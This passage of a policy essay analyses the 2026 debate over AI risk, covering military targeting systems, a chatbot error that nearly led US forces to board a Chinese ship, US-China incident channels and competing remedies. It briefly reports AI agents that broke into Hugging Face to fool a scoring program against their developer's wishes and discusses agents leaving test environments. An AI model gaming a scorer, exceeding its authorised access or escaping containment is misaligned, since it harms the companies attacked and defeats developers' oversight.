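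He later made the point more sharply on the All-In podcast, mocking developers who say they have built Frankenstein and then propose a world government for AI. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late for that, he said, they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves. He complained that businesses were desperate for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models but couldn't get it.

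David Sacks, who stepped down as White House AI czar earlier in 2026 but still advises Trump, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Suppose, for illustration, that compulsory testing costs $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on testing, while a start-up with $30 million would spend a third. The large company might welcome such a rule even if it made nobody safer.

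This is a good reason to examine what a company proposes, although lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The charge also doesn't prove that the danger is invented, since a company can profit from a true warning. Vance himself dropped the charge in Amodei's case, saying in the podcast that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and that his position was "not about regulatory capture".

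By September 2026 Sacks had also changed his argument. KUNR reports that he backed the idea of a slowdown and told the heads of the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He and Vance have a point, because a company that believes it might kill everyone can stop work immediately. But a less careful competitor would carry on. An agreement to slow down together would solve this, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's permission to make one.

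### Misuse by any government

In the autumn debate, "misuse" usually meant misuse by foreigners or criminals. The Nation and Foreign Policy In Focus objected to this usage. The Nation argued that talk of uncontrollable machines distracts from the harm done by AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters", and gave Israel's war in Gaza as its main example.

In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to list suspected militants to kill. His sources said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that rate of error, some 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a listed man entered his family home, so that the army could bomb him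 there. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The Nation adds that the United States and Iran have both reportedly used Anthropic's models in their war, and that Israel sells its military technology to governments such as the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Anthropic had linked an influence operation to Emirati officials, and Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after China, as potential abusers.

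If Abraham's sources are right, "obedient" doesn't quite describe Lavender. The army chose to use it and accept its mistakes, so the deaths resulted from misuse. But nobody ordered the system to list the wrong people, so its errors also caused part of the harm. The Nation quotes the writer Richard Seymour's claim that the purposes embodied in a technology are always human. That fairly describes a targeting list, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI wanted them to break into another company to fool a scoring program.

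Feffer reaches a similar conclusion in his column with a different argument. He dismisses the hope of simply building a "do no harm" rule into every AI system, because armies already use AI to help select targets. He also fears that AI used in war will fail to tell enemies from civilians elsewhere, just as some soldiers fail to when they come home. The comparison is loose, because a model doesn't learn from a battle unless somebody trains it on the results. Betley's experiments with insecure code do suggest, however, that the effects of training a model on a narrow harmful behaviour can spread to its other behaviour.

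Feffer mostly criticizes Trump, whom he accuses of having already carried out the kind of hostile takeover that people fear from a machine. Whether or not that political judgement is right, limits on AI require leaders who accept limits on themselves. Feffer notes that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic technology under international control. The Soviet Union, which was behind, refused, and an arms race followed.

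His preferred remedy is Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers build AI systems to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, says a baby's control over its mother is the best example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Nobody yet knows how to train that instinct into an AI reliably, so the suggestion mostly restates the alignment problem.

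The Nation calls for governments to nationalise AI companies, create an international system against proliferation and punish those who use AI to commit war crimes. Nationalisation conflicts with the rest of the article because it would give the most capable models to the governments the article accuses of abusing weaker ones. Punishment would then have to restrain those governments, but neither the United States nor Israel belongs to the International Criminal Court. Still, both writers identify a real gap, since chip controls, customer checks and a faster American programme all leave Washington free to do as it likes.

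### A Chinese ship and a chatbot's mistake

On 18 September CNN published a story that supported neither of the main camps. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Some later accounts date the incident to September, the month of CNN's story.

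The mistake concerned the ship's cargo, not its identity. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account, in which an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format and sent it out.

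Commanders believed the report. Boarding teams were preparing and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, realised a chatbot had supplied the finding and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the ship continued its voyage. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them.

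One source said the false report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China could have answered a boarding with only a protest. All the accounts rest on CNN's four anonymous sources. US Central Command didn't immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying.

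If the account is accurate, a chatbot made an ordinary factual error where errors are dangerous, and no hostile state misused AI and no machine pursued an aim of its own. The danger grows when analysts use such tools to search for rare things. In an invented example, one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot always spots it but also wrongly flags one harmless ship in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships, it would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so any single alarm would have only a 9% chance of being right. Even a fairly accurate tool therefore needs checking before anyone launches aircraft.

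Pressure to compete probably made such mistakes more likely. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. He promised to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models and to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some barriers are pointless, but a useful check, such as having a second analyst verify the source of a finding, would also look like a bureaucratic barrier.

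### Replies from Beijing and Moscow

Chinese leaders publicly took loss of control more seriously than Trump did. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This matches the language of China's safety framework. It also suits Beijing, which gains from being treated as a partner in managing AI instead of a threat to contain.

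Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Until then, companies that couldn't import the chips could often rent time on them abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

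Moscow was more dismissive of the idea that AI could turn on humans. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, told a Moscow forum that fear of an AI apocalypse had spread because chatbots had entered most people's daily lives. In Vzglyad's *Захарова объяснила массовые страхи перед искусственным интеллектом*, she says that the predictions usually concern a future superintelligence and that nothing irreparable has happened yet. The newspaper adds that her ministry sees growing military and political risks from AI. Her explanation may account for ordinary people's worry but not for that of researchers, who were raising the subject long before chatbots became popular.

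### What companies and governments agreed

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, which AFP describes as a commitment to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has some value because a company that refuses an audit after promising one will have to explain itself. But the companies that most need checking could presumably choose a lenient auditor or withdraw.

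On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That deadline is at the beginning of February 2027, counting from the announcement. Under its charter, the force must also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks.

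Trump said the Force's purpose was to keep America in the lead, but its work is broader. At the first meeting, members set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. They also assigned a study of AI risks to the president's science council, which Sacks helps lead. The council will consult Nobel laureates. If it concludes that loss of control is a serious risk, the administration, which has mocked the idea, will have to respond to its own advisers.

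The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's founding memorandum, which targets misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. The memorandum doesn't list systems that act outside their instructions. Prosecutors might still be able to bring a case over an incident like the Hugging Face attack if a company acted unlawfully, but most hacking crimes require intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted against its developer's wishes.

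In late September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an AI safety channel with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yet within days Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. The two positions are compatible only if the dialogue is limited to exchanging information.

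In November, Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue would let each side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is wider than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

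The case of the Chinese ship shows that such a promise might require little. Humans asked the chatbot, sent the report and prepared the boarding, so the operation would have fully complied. Humans also caught the mistake, but only because they went back to the source of the claim. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

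At the end of November all these arrangements were new, and none had produced a public result. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Remedies that work against both threats

The rival camps propose more similar remedies than their speeches suggest. The table sets out judgements, not measurements, of each remedy's likely effect, including its effect on governments that misuse AI themselves.

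| Remedy | Supporters | Loss of control | Hostile states | Misuse by one's own government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | Clayton | Helps contain agents | Hinders theft | Little effect |
| Outside testing | Amodei, signers of the accord | Helps | Helps | Helps only if it covers military systems |
| Incident channels | Bessent, Xi | Speeds up the response | Makes mistaken retaliation less likely | Could expose errors |
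| Defensive tools for companies | Vance | Limits the damage | Helps, unless attackers get the tools | Little effect |
| A slower pace | Amodei, Ansari | Buys time | May shrink the lead | Delays new weapons |
| Staying first | Trump, Clayton | Leaves less time for checks | Helps if rivals can't copy | Adds to its power |

Better security has the fewest opponents, and people can support it without agreeing on which threat is more likely. Isolated networks, limited credentials and alarms that staff act on hinder both a spy trying to copy a model and an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. OpenAI's failures in July would have been just as serious if a foreign intelligence service had exploited them.

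Outside testing serves both aims if testers separately check how much a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it stays within its instructions when it has a reason not to. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so an audit that covered only one would not address the other camp's fear.

Incident channels are meant for cases where one country's stray AI agent looks like another country's attack. The UAE newspaper Al Bayan summarises an analysis in The National Interest that proposes how to build one. Washington and Beijing would first agree on definitions of "loss of control" and "AI-enabled attack" and on which incidents require immediate notice. The channel would include soldiers and engineers as well as diplomats. The analysis warns that a crisis can produce panic as easily as restraint, so the two countries should set up the channel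 beforehand.

A hotline still has a credibility problem. A government caught spying could falsely claim that its agent had acted without authorization, so a government making that claim truthfully might not be believed. To convince the other side, it would have to share logs, which could reveal what its systems can do. A government might also not know what an agent had done. Private companies developed more than 90% of the most notable models in 2025, according to the same analysis, and OpenAI took almost two months to discover the Medicare breach. A hotline therefore depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments.

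Vance's proposal to share defensive tools would help against both human and AI attackers, but attackers could also use the tools to find flaws to exploit. If every company that asked got them, criminals and spies would soon have them too, since they already steal customers' access to AI services. Giving the tools first to hospitals, water companies and the maintainers of widely used software would protect many people while keeping the list of users short. The dispute over who gets access and when doesn't depend on whether the attacker is human.

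### Where the remedies conflict

The clearest conflict is over speed, and its size depends on how far ahead the United States is. If every American company held back its next model for three months of outside testing, American companies would still release first if Chinese models lag by seven months, Epoch AI's average. If the lag is two to three months, as Asia Society estimates, the delay would use up the whole lead. Testing before release also slows development less than a halt to training would, because researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. For the same reason, people concerned about loss of control may find it insufficient, since much of what they fear could happen inside a laboratory before any release.

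Chip controls can ease this conflict by lengthening the lead. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, and said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy under licence. But the controls also irritate Beijing, whose cooperation an incident channel needs. Xi continued the talks despite November's restrictions, which suggests that Beijing currently values the talks enough to tolerate some pressure. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

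A second conflict is between secrecy and shared safety work. The more an AI company fears spies, the fewer people it wants to let in, but outside evaluators need access to the same models and records that a spy would want. Background checks and secure rooms can make this manageable within one country. Sharing safety work between Washington and Beijing is much harder because some findings are also useful for attack. A rival could use test results showing which software flaws a model can exploit almost as a list of targets, though it would gain little advantage from a method for detecting that an agent has left its test environment.

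Even harmless-looking research can help a rival. If American researchers published a reliable way to keep agents within their instructions, Chinese companies could use it to make their systems less likely to escape, and the Chinese military could use it to make its hacking agents more obedient. Someone who mainly fears a rogue AI should want the method published everywhere, while someone who mainly fears Beijing might want it classified.
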